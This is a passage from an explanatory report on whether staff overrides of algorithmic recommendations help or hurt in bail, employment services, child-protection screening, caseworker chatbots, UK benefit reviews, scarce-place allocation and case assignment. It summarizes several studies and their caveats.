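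Stronger judges were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, and less likely to require money. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, part of these judges' advantage came from helping them rather than predicting their behaviour. The algorithm recommended detention or different levels of check-in, so the comparison may credit judges for a kind of decision the algorithm was not designed to make.

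### Swedish caseworkers with two aims

Bail is an unusually clear test of whether overrides improve accuracy because the law gives judges one measurable aim. Employment services usually have several. Sweden's tries to help the people most likely to stay unemployed, but it also tries to get as many people as possible into work through its programmes. These aims conflict when the people most likely to stay unemployed are not the ones who would benefit most from the programmes.

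*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 of the service's caseworkers in 2022. An algorithm used 26 variables to predict whether each jobseeker would find work within six months. It then recommended either searching independently or joining a programme, ranging from interview coaching to vocational training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score, held a remote meeting and made the decision. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, and the service did not allocate caseworkers to slots systematically, so the assignment was close to random. This allowed Rambjer to adapt the method from the bail study.

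The first measure is how well caseworkers reserve programmes for people who would struggle without them. Suppose two caseworkers each send 30 of 100 jobseekers to programmes and leave 70 to search independently. If 42 of the first caseworker's 70 find work and only 38 of the second's do, the first has done better. This measure doesn't depend on whether the programmes work, because it counts only people who did not attend one.

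By this measure, caseworkers did worse than the algorithm would have done. The employment rate among people they left to search independently was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm itself classified only 68% of jobseekers correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and relied heavily on the characteristics of people's postcodes. The service updated it in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

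But poor prediction may not be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, the service's coaching programme, and sometimes they wrote that the person was likely to find work anyway. These jobseekers found work more often than they would have under random assignment, which suggests that the caseworkers could recognize good prospects. Rambjer concludes that other aims must explain part of the loss. However, caseworkers could predict better than chance and still be less accurate than the algorithm.

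Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often were less likely to find work, even when Rambjer excluded people who were still in a programme at the follow-up. If the caseworkers had been giving up some accuracy about need to place people in programmes that would help them more, total employment should have risen rather than fallen. One sign of such a trade-off is that caseworkers who judged need less accurately than the algorithm had higher employment among the people they sent to programmes. They may have chosen people who would benefit, or just people who were easier to place in jobs.

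Caseworkers also seem to have been correcting what they saw as unfairness. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their actual job prospects justified, and caseworkers responded by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes. This reduced the imbalance but lowered employment among the Swedish-born, without changing it among immigrants.

### When the displayed score was wrong

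The Allegheny County hotline provides more encouraging evidence. After introducing the first version of its screening tool, the county discovered that a glitch had been feeding wrong data into some of the scores. The main fault was that database queries returned zeros, so the tool could treat a person with a long record as having none. The errors in the scores were often small. The county disclosed them, so researchers could calculate what each score should have been and compare it with the one the screener saw.

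*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When a score was too low, they generally still investigated the cases that warranted it. They did worse when a score was wrongly so high that they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case. The study found a slight tendency towards automation bias in those cases, though the approval rule could have produced the same pattern by making cases harder to dismiss.

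Screeners may not have noticed the errors. They may have based their decisions mainly on the call and the family's records, which would usually agree with a correct score and less often with a wrong one. Adherence would then fall for wrong scores even if screeners paid little attention to any score. The county would still have benefited from having people decide on evidence that the glitch did not affect.

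The study also found that the screeners' decisions had smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone. Introducing the tool had not changed these disparities, so the difference apparently came from keeping the screeners rather than from giving them the tool.

Judges in Maryland have been less successful at resisting errors. The hotline study cites research by Bushway and colleagues on sentencing there, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to disregard recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they sentenced more leniently when the recommendation was mistakenly too low.

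The hotline result is consistent with the findings on bail judges and Swedish caseworkers because the studies made different comparisons. The studies of judges and caseworkers compared their decisions with those of algorithms that worked as intended. The hotline study tested whether screeners treated faulty scores differently from sound ones, and they could do this well and still be less accurate than a tool without the glitch. An agency might reasonably keep human screeners to guard against faults even if their overrides slightly reduced accuracy when the tool was working properly.

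### When staff are likely to override well

The quality of staff's private information probably explains some of the difference between these settings. A hotline screener speaks to the caller and can read the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history looks odd to the screener. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. Swedish caseworkers had one remote meeting with someone they didn't know. But access to information is not enough, because the stronger and weaker judges received the same kind of report.

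Staff also need to learn which information matters, and most get little help with this. In Sweden, a local office took over anyone sent to a programme, and jobseekers who searched independently could meet a different caseworker at every follow-up, so a caseworker who wrongly believed that confident people find jobs quickly would have few chances to discover the mistake. Feedback narrowed the gap between people and algorithms in the study by Lin and colleagues. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges more about the released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, including characteristics that the algorithm does not record. They did not test this, and judges would still not learn whether the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released.

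Researchers may also measure a different aim from the one staff are pursuing. The Swedish service told caseworkers to consider jobseekers' preferences as well as their prospects. A caseworker who respects a parent's wish to avoid a full-time course may score badly on Rambjer's measures while doing what the service asked. Researchers cannot call such an override a mistake until the agency has decided how much the parent's wish should count. This argument applies less to the bail judges because their legal aim was narrow.

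An agency that wanted to let only its best staff override would have trouble identifying them. The average judge in the bail study handled about 600 cases over more than three years and released about 500 people. With numbers that small, luck alone could easily move a judge's misconduct rate by three points in either direction, and the average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. The agency would therefore approve some judges who had only been lucky and exclude some good ones. Some of the difference between judges did persist, since a judge predicted from the first half of their cases to be one point worse than the algorithm was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. The estimates are more useful for finding out what good judges have in common, which the city could then teach to other judges or add to the algorithm.

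### Recommending only where it should help

Another approach is to change when the software gives advice. Most developers design a recommendation as if it would be carried out automatically, although it only influences what a person decides. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms, and the assisted people did best in only 16.

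In their model, an algorithm can recommend an action, recommend the opposite action or give no recommendation. Each case depends on what the person would decide without advice and whether that person would follow advice to do something else. They assume that advice never pushes anyone away from the action it recommends. A recommendation can then change the outcome only if the person would otherwise have chosen differently and is willing to comply. Its value depends on whether it improves those particular decisions, and an algorithm that is right on average can still make them worse.

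For example, suppose screeners receive 100 reports from relatives and 100 from anonymous callers, and 12 in each group are serious. Each report then has a 12% chance of being serious, which is above the earlier 10% threshold for investigating. Without advice, screeners would dismiss 40 reports in each group. Relatives know the household, and screeners choose well after talking to them, so only one of the 40 dismissed reports is serious. Anonymous callers reveal little, so five of the 40 dismissed reports are serious.

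| If screeners followed a recommendation to investigate all reports | Relatives | Anonymous callers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra serious cases found | 1 | 5 |
| Extra false alarms | 39 | 35 |
| Net benefit, counted in false alarms | 9 − 39 = −30 | 45 − 35 = +10 |

The tool should recommend investigating the anonymous reports and make no recommendation on those from relatives, even though its prediction is the same for both. Withholding the recommendation would help even if nobody feared blame, because it leaves the decision to screeners in cases where they know more.

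McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with advice from randomly assigned algorithms. The best version was designed to influence only the decisions people were unsure about, on the assumption that they would follow advice selectively. People who used it made better decisions than either unassisted people or the best algorithm alone. Although hypothetical hiring differs greatly from child protection, and the participants had no supervisor to answer to, the result shows that people and algorithms together can make better decisions than either can alone.

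Designing such a tool requires data on what staff decide without advice. An agency could collect these data before introducing the tool, or by hiding recommendations in a random sample of cases. For an agency that doesn't know when staff would comply, McLaughlin and Spiess show how to choose recommendations that limit the worst possible result, assuming people comply more readily where they decide badly. A public agency also needs to know which unaided decisions were mistakes, which is harder to find out because of the selective labels problem. Staff may also start to draw conclusions from the absence of a recommendation. If they noticed that the tool made no recommendations on reports from relatives, they might conclude that those reports were safe and dismiss more of them.

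### Assistants that answer caseworkers' questions

Agencies and charities have begun to give caseworkers chatbots that answer questions about benefit rules. Most of these questions have a correct answer, which is useful for research. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other programmes but do not decide on applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

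Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers answered without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so they could vary the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. The suggestions came from language models released in 2024, but because the researchers set the accuracy, the results are also some evidence of how staff would respond to better models.

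Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. The gain was 8 points with the least accurate suggestions and 27 points when at least 96% of suggestions were right. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* reported the overall result as an improvement of about 40%, which is the 21-point gain as a proportion of 49%. It did not mention wrong suggestions.

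Wrong suggestions made caseworkers considerably less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers without help were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points, while a correct one raised it by 35. The drop was largest on easy questions, which caseworkers without help answered correctly about 75% of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that by about two thirds, so many people evidently abandoned an answer they would have got right.

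Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues consider this the larger problem as chatbots improve. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots, and their opinions of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy. They were therefore poor at judging which suggestions to follow and which to override.

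Telling caseworkers to trust the chatbot more, or less, would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to search for information, likewise found that trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong. Caseworkers need a way to tell whether an answer is right. Nava, the company whose product inspired the Los Angeles experiment, built a chatbot that cites its sources, so a caseworker could check the rule. Gosciak and colleagues did not test whether citations help, and checking takes time. More than a third of their participants failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully.

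Real use would also differ from the experiment because caseworkers would have to write their own questions and could consult a manual or a colleague. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a sample that the researchers posed as open questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a separate 14-week pilot.

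The experiment also shows roughly how accurate a chatbot must be for its suggestions to help. Across the 35 questions, a correct suggestion helped about twice as much as a wrong one hurt, so suggestions would raise accuracy if more than about a third of them were right. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion added only about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50, so more than 80% would have to be right. The second figure is very uncertain because only four questions were easy, but it suggests that a chatbot with 85% accuracy could help a lot with obscure rules and very little with the ones caseworkers already know.

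## Whether acting on predictions leaves people better off

The caseworkers in Los Angeles were answering questions about benefit rules, and a client usually gains from a correct answer. A correct risk score is less directly useful, because it does not show whether a visit would make a child safer.

Suppose an agency can make 100 visits and has two groups of 100 families to choose from.

| | High-risk group | Medium-risk group |
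|---|---|---|
| Families harmed if nobody visits | 40 | 20 |
| Families harmed if the agency visits all of them | 38 | 12 |
| Harms prevented by 100 visits | 2 | 8 |

In this example, an agency that chooses families by predicted risk will visit the high-risk group and prevent two harms. It could have prevented eight by visiting families who were half as likely to come to harm. A more accurate model would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

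Visits might do little for the families at highest risk because other services are already involved, or because their problems are too serious for a visit to solve. One visit may make a difference to a family at medium risk.

The benefit of a visit is the risk without it minus the risk with it. Ranking families by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit if families at greater risk also gain more from a visit. This happens, for example, when visits prevent the same share of harms in every group. If visits prevented a quarter of the harms in both groups, they would prevent 10 in the high-risk group and 5 in the medium-risk group. The order can stay the same even if the share falls somewhat as risk rises. In the table, visits prevent 40% of the harms in the medium-risk group but only 5% in the high-risk group, where they would have to prevent more than 20% to do more good than in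 the medium-risk group.

The earlier threshold formula applies only if investigating a serious case prevents all of the harm. If an investigation prevents only half of it, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18% for an agency that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm.

An agency can estimate risk from old records, but to estimate benefit it has to compare people it helped with similar people it did not help, preferably with help assigned at random. Rambjer had no such comparison and so could not tell whether Swedish caseworkers had picked the people who would gain most from programmes.

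### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to children after one of Colorado's largest counties gave its staff a risk tool. The 17-month trial began in November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, produced by a tool similar to Allegheny County's. They saw no score for the other households. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

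The tool summarized a family's history, which staff could also look up themselves, and did not factor in the current allegation. Teams heard the allegation read out before anyone checked the score. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it, and teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to count six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

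| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

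All six measures fell, though none of the changes is significant on its own at the 5% level. An equally weighted index of the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). That drop is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children whom the county removed from home during the trial and the other children.

The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. If they instead count each relevant hospital visit once, the fall is 13% and the *p*-value is 0.10. The margin of error for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the tool helped children, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped. Reassuringly, the 11% of children in the tool group whose scores were temporarily unavailable when staff tried to look them up had outcomes similar to those of the control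 group.

The county achieved this without investigating more families. It investigated about 30% of reports, and access to the tool did not raise that rate. Staff also did not simply follow the score, since children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low scores. The tool hardly changed this, even though high scores predicted more hospital visits of the kinds in the index.

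Grimon and Mills suggest that staff were considering how much good another investigation would do. In the year before the report, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another one might have added little. Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier. Their notes also suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains came mostly from complicated reports, including those that staff said they were uncertain about. The score may have saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation.

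This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not measure what individual visits achieved. The visits would also have had to be very effective. The tool group had about 3.4 fewer injury admissions per 100 children. If, for every 100 children, the tool led teams to visit 10 they would otherwise have left out, in place of 10 others, each swap would have had to prevent about a third of an admission, twice the average per child in the control group. Teams could have achieved this by finding the few children heading for repeated admissions. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, which is consistent with this, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But a smaller true effect would be easier to explain, especially since a similar score visibly changed only two decisions in the Douglas County transcripts.

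The results on inequality are less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but this could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software problem. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated both groups at comparable rates. That would be a large improvement, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

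### Whether the tool would do better alone

Grimon and Mills also conclude that staff with the tool would do better than the tool alone. The trial only compared staff with and without the tool, because letting an algorithm decide was legally and practically infeasible. The comparison with the tool alone comes from two simulations. One sets bounds on how well the algorithm could have done without human oversight, and the other tests whether staff should have relied on the score slightly more than they did.

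These simulations have more data than the bail studies had. Hospitals record injuries whether or not the county investigates, so researchers can see what happened to the high-scoring children whose cases staff did not investigate. But they cannot see what would have happened to those children if the county had investigated.

In the earlier example of 100 visits, suppose staff visit the medium-risk group, whereas the tool alone would have sent them to the high-risk group. If visits have the effects in the table, staff prevent eight harms and the tool would have prevented two. If visits instead prevent 40% of harms in both groups, staff still prevent eight, but the tool would have prevented 16. In both cases, researchers would observe 40 harms among high-risk families without visits and 12 among medium-risk families with them. To judge whether staff prevented more harm than the tool would have,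 researchers have to find out or assume how well visits work for the families that staff did not visit.

The tool was also easy to outperform because it did not use the current allegation. A child with no history whose teacher reports clear signs of sexual abuse could get a low score, although state law requires an investigation. Almost any sensible person who had heard the allegation could improve on the tool here. A tool that used the hotline worker's notes might do considerably better on its own, so the conclusion applies to this kind of tool and not to algorithms in general.

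### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

Acting on a prediction can also harm people who had no problem to begin with. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, on a very large scale. The overpayments it is trying to reduce came to £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

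In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the model would help staff prioritize cases, and the department said its staff would always decide each one. A minister had said on 22 October, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The test is compatible with that answer because a review checks whether a payment is correct and may find an honest mistake or an underpayment.

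The news report also said that only 21% of reviews find payment errors, a figure it credited to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School. The group worked with a charity, the Welfare Benefits Unit, whose page *Targeted Case Review* links to the September 2026 report on the project, *Millions Reviewed*.

DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews from the programme's start in 2022 to March 2025, of which 243,600 (21%) found an incorrect claim. That share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the number of reviews grew from about 24,000 to 924,000 a year.

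None of this measures the new model's accuracy. In a December 2024 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister said the department did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select these reviews. The 21% is useful mainly as a benchmark the model should beat.

More than 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a news report on the York group's findings, people under review have 14 days to prove that they are entitled to the benefit, may lose it if they fail, and often have to find documents from years earlier. Jed Meers, one of the researchers, said that most people under review turn out to have received the right amount, but first go through weeks of stress. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits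 Administration* and concluded that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process. Such a small number of interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are.

The department's promise that staff will make the decisions does not prevent this harm. The department demands documents before the decision, so a claimant with a correct claim has already gone through the review by the time an official approves the claim. The department also keeps some of the model's selection criteria secret to stop people from gaming them, which makes it harder for claimants to question why the model selected them.

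DWP estimates that the reviews up to March 2025 will save £1,168 million, or about £1,000 per review. When staff find an overpayment, the department assumes how long it would otherwise have continued and counts those future payments as saved. The estimate leaves out the cost of nearly 6,000 reviewing staff, as well as claimants' time and worry. With an error rate of 21%, the reviews are worthwhile on average only if correcting one claim outweighs the trouble caused to almost four people whose claims were correct.

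A better way of selecting claims for review could help both the department and claimants. In 2024–25 the department found 187,800 incorrect claims by reviewing 923,630. If a model raised the share of incorrect claims among those reviewed to 30%, the department could find the same number with 626,000 reviews and spare almost 300,000 people. If it instead did as many reviews as before, it would find more errors but spare far fewer claimants. Even if the model works well, the trial will therefore not show how much claimants gain, because that depends on how many reviews the department decides to do.

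What the model looks for also matters to claimants. The National Audit Office reports that people missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion across all benefits in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have entitled them to more. A review could help these people, but a model that searches only for overpayments would not target them. The York researchers also warn, according to IBTimes UK, that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. Even if a higher share of flags were correct, the remaining false alarms could still fall disproportionately on some groups.

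One of those earlier tools scores requests for advances, which are loans to new claimants. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's previous top official said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It also lists payment timeliness among the effects on people whose requests the model refers for review. Even a short delay may harm someone who needs an advance to buy food.

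### When acting on a prediction changes the data

A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows staff reviewing claims with high scores and the results going back into the algorithm. These results could help improve the model. But a prediction affects where staff look and what they do, and therefore what the agency later records, so the new data can make predictions look better or worse than they are.

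Suppose a tool flags half the people in a caseload at random, so that flagged and unflagged people are alike. Staff act on 80% of the flagged cases and 20% of the others. The table uses invented figures to show what the agency would record for three kinds of action.

| Action and recorded outcome | Chance of outcome if staff act | Chance if they do not | Recorded rate, flagged | Recorded rate, others |
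|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a family; court orders removal | 10% | 2% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Review a claim; agency finds an error | 20% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| Help a parent who may miss payments; arrears build up | 10% | 30% | 14% | 26% |

In each row, the difference between the recorded rates equals the difference in how often staff act, multiplied by the effect of acting on the recorded outcome. For the families, that is 60% of 8 percentage points, or 4.8 points. Removal is more than twice as common among the randomly flagged families only because investigators visited more of them, but this makes the flags appear to identify families at higher risk.

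In the benefit claims example, the true error rate is 20% in both groups, but the agency records only the errors its reviews find. If it treats every unreviewed claim as correct and trains a new model on the results, the new model will predict that people like those flagged earlier are four times as likely to have an incorrect claim. Staff will then review more of their claims and find more errors, and the next year's data will seem to confirm the forecast again. Training only on reviewed claims would remove the false difference in this example, since reviews find errors in 20% of both groups. With real data, it would bring back the selective labels problem, because staff do not choose claims for review at random.

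In the last row, the flagged parents appear safer because help worked. DWP uses a model of this kind to identify child maintenance arrangements that may break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's October 2026 press release, *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. If developers retrained such a model on the results without recording who had received help, it could start to score cases like the rescued ones as low risk. Caseworkers might then stop helping them, and arrears would rise again.

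The distortion disappears if staff act equally often on flagged and unflagged cases. The Colorado teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, so the scores probably did little to cause the outcomes they predicted. Using outcomes recorded outside the agency also helps, because a county's decision to investigate directly affects whether a court removes a child but has much less effect on whether a hospital records a broken arm.

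An agency can also check a random sample of cases regardless of their scores. DWP already does this each year to estimate fraud and error, and its 2025–26 sample included Universal Credit. If it also scored the sampled claims, without letting the scores affect how staff checked them, it could find out how many errors the model misses as well as how many it finds.

### Who gets a scarce place

An agency with too few places must still decide how to share them out, even when its predictions are well tested. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two simple rules for doing this. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the highest-priority category, then moves to the next until it runs out of places. They assume that if it can serve only part of a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of a place. Under weighted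 shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the places.

Suppose 200 people want housing support, 100 from a town and 100 from nearby villages. The high-priority category contains 80 of the townspeople and 20 of the villagers, and the lower-priority category contains the rest. The weighted rule gives 60% of places to the high-priority category and 40% to the other.

| Places available | Strict ranking: share of townspeople and villagers served | Weighted shares: townspeople and villagers served |
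|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% and 60% | 84% and 66% |
| 100 | 80% and 20% | 56% and 44% |
| 50 | 40% and 10% | 28% and 22% |

Both rules treat villagers and townspeople in the same category alike. In the example, though, cutting the places from 150 to 100 under strict ranking raises a townsperson's chance from one and a half times a villager's to four times, while under weighted shares the ratio stays at about 1.3. If the high-priority category had contained no villagers, strict ranking would have given them no places once the number fell to 100. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the ratio can become arbitrarily large as places become scarcer.

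Under strict ranking, the gap in percentage points instead grows from 30 to 60 and then shrinks back to 30, because with 50 places most townspeople also miss out. An agency that reported only this gap could claim that inequality fell as places dropped from 100 to 50, even though a villager's chance halved.

Under strict ranking, the chances of people near the cut-off also depend on who else applies. If high-priority applicants take 100 of 150 places, 50 are left for the 100 people in the lower-priority category. Each additional high-priority applicant takes one of those 50 places and lowers each lower-priority applicant's chance by one percentage point, even though that person's needs have not changed.

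Moon and Guha use these results to argue that agencies should not mistake efficient ranking for "doing more with less". A better ranking changes who gets a place without creating more places. But they measure only who receives a place, not how much it helps. If people in the high-priority category benefit much more than others, strict ranking may be justified despite the inequality it produces.

Weighted shares can be a sensible compromise when an agency does not know who benefits most, because they avoid the worst result, although they never give the best one. In the example of 100 visits, going strictly by risk prevented two harms and going by benefit prevented eight. Giving 60 visits to the high-risk group and 40 to the medium-risk group would prevent 4.4. If the agency was wrong about the effects, and visits prevented eight harms per 100 in the high-risk group and two in the medium-risk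 group, the same split would prevent 5.6, compared with eight for strict ranking by risk.

Drawing lots for the places within each risk category can also help the agency find out which ranking is right. Chance alone then decides who in a category is served, so the agency can compare winners with losers to learn how much the service helps people at each level of risk. If it instead served the categories in strict order and drew lots only at the cut-off, it would learn this only for the category in which it had places for some people but not all.

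## When the system allocates the work

Agencies have to ration their staff's time as well as places on a service. Somebody decides which analyst takes a difficult file, which restaurant an inspector visits next and which ward admits a patient waiting in the emergency department. Software that makes or guides these choices reduces the discretion of managers, inspectors and ward staff.

### Assigning cases in Peru

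Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, fines companies that break environmental rules. After notifying a company of the charges, it has nine months to finish the case, or twelve with an extension. If it misses the deadline, it must drop the case. Team leaders traditionally decided which legal analyst took which case. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, so it hired dozens of temporary analysts and built an algorithm to assign cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this algorithm with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

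The algorithm treated each analyst's workload as a knapsack problem, which is named after the task of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. Here the bag is the analyst's time, and a case's value reflects how important or urgent it is. Suppose an analyst has ten days and three cases:

| Case | Days needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

Starting with A, the most valuable case, leaves four days. That is too few for B or C, so the total value is 9. B and C together take exactly ten days and are worth 13. Anyone can check every combination of three cases, but analysts in the trial had about 15 each, and 15 cases allow 32,768 combinations.

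The answer depends on how accurate the estimates of the days needed are. OEFA's algorithm based these on a case's economic sector and complexity, regardless of who would do the work. If B takes eight days because it raises a legal question that is new to this analyst, the analyst no longer has time for both B and C and should do A instead. A team leader who knew this could give B to somebody else.

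Before the knapsack step, the algorithm shuffled the cases in each sector at random and split them as evenly as possible among the analysts. It then worked out which cases each analyst should do and when. After 100 such shuffles, the agency used the one with the most cases scheduled to finish by 31 December 2023. The software therefore optimized each analyst's schedule but assigned cases to analysts largely at random. When the algorithm ran, 34 of the analysts had not yet joined the agency.

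The algorithm first produced lists for everyone in the trial. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen group, and team leaders handed out those cases as they saw fit. In a separate randomization, only some cases displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore.

| | Managers assigned cases | Algorithm assigned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 39 | 56 |
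| Cases | 572 | 833 |
| Cases finished by 31 December | 44% | 38% |
| Effect of showing dates, comparing cases of the same analyst | +5.3 points | +0.5 points |

After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that automated assignment lowered timely completion by 5 percentage points, or about 42 of the 833 cases. Before the trial, they had registered a prediction that it would raise timely completion. Their paper gives 40% as the completion rate when managers assigned the cases, but its tables show that this is the average for all cases.

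The evidence for this loss is moderate. Adjusting only for economic sector gives an estimate of 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also simulated 1,000 random reassignments of the analysts to the two groups, and about 7% gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Before the trial began, the agency dropped seven of the 46 lists that managers were meant to fill but only two of the algorithm's 58, which may have made the groups less alike.

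Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points across the trial, with similar uncertainty. The benefit appeared mainly in cases assigned by managers, although the difference from cases assigned by the algorithm was not statistically significant. Some of the benefit may have come from analysts putting dated cases ahead of undated ones. Among analysts with algorithm-made lists, those who saw dates on all their cases did not clearly finish more than those who saw dates on half.

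Neither change detectably affected fines or appeals, so there is no sign that managers' analysts finished more cases by doing worse legal work. But the estimate for fines is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a half, and it covers only cases that ended in a fine.

Ferreira and Cermeño León think the algorithm did worse because it stopped managers from matching complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts' cases were 15 points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. When the algorithm assigned it, the difference was only 3 points. The fall in timely completion was also concentrated in complex cases, though in one of the two analyses that tested this, the pattern was too weak to rule out chance.

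They describe the managers' advantage as soft information, such as knowing who writes well or copes under pressure. However, the matching they measured was by years of legal experience, which the agency has on file. More than 60% of the analysts were also new, so managers can't have known them well. The trial may therefore show the harm of leaving recorded experience out of an algorithm more than the value of what only managers knew.

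Managers could not override the algorithm's lists, and Ferreira and Cermeño León say that a system that let them do so might give different results. They also point out that the trial left managers with fewer analysts to assign work to. Managers may therefore have matched analysts to cases more carefully than they could have for the whole staff.

### Choosing whom to audit or inspect

Tax inspectors in Senegal also did better than an algorithm at choosing which taxpayers to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm's audits detected less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, though reducing it is a common reason for taking such choices away from officials.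 Ferreira also co-authored this study.

The size of the inspectors' advantage is unclear. In the 2025 abstract, the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' did, but a later version of the abstract by Bachas and colleagues gives 47%. An early account, *How to target enforcement at scale* (2021), found similar rates of evasion in both halves and attributed the inspectors' higher fines to their choice of larger firms. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank and reproduced all of its main results from the data and code, which makes a computing error unlikely but does not explain why the estimate changed.

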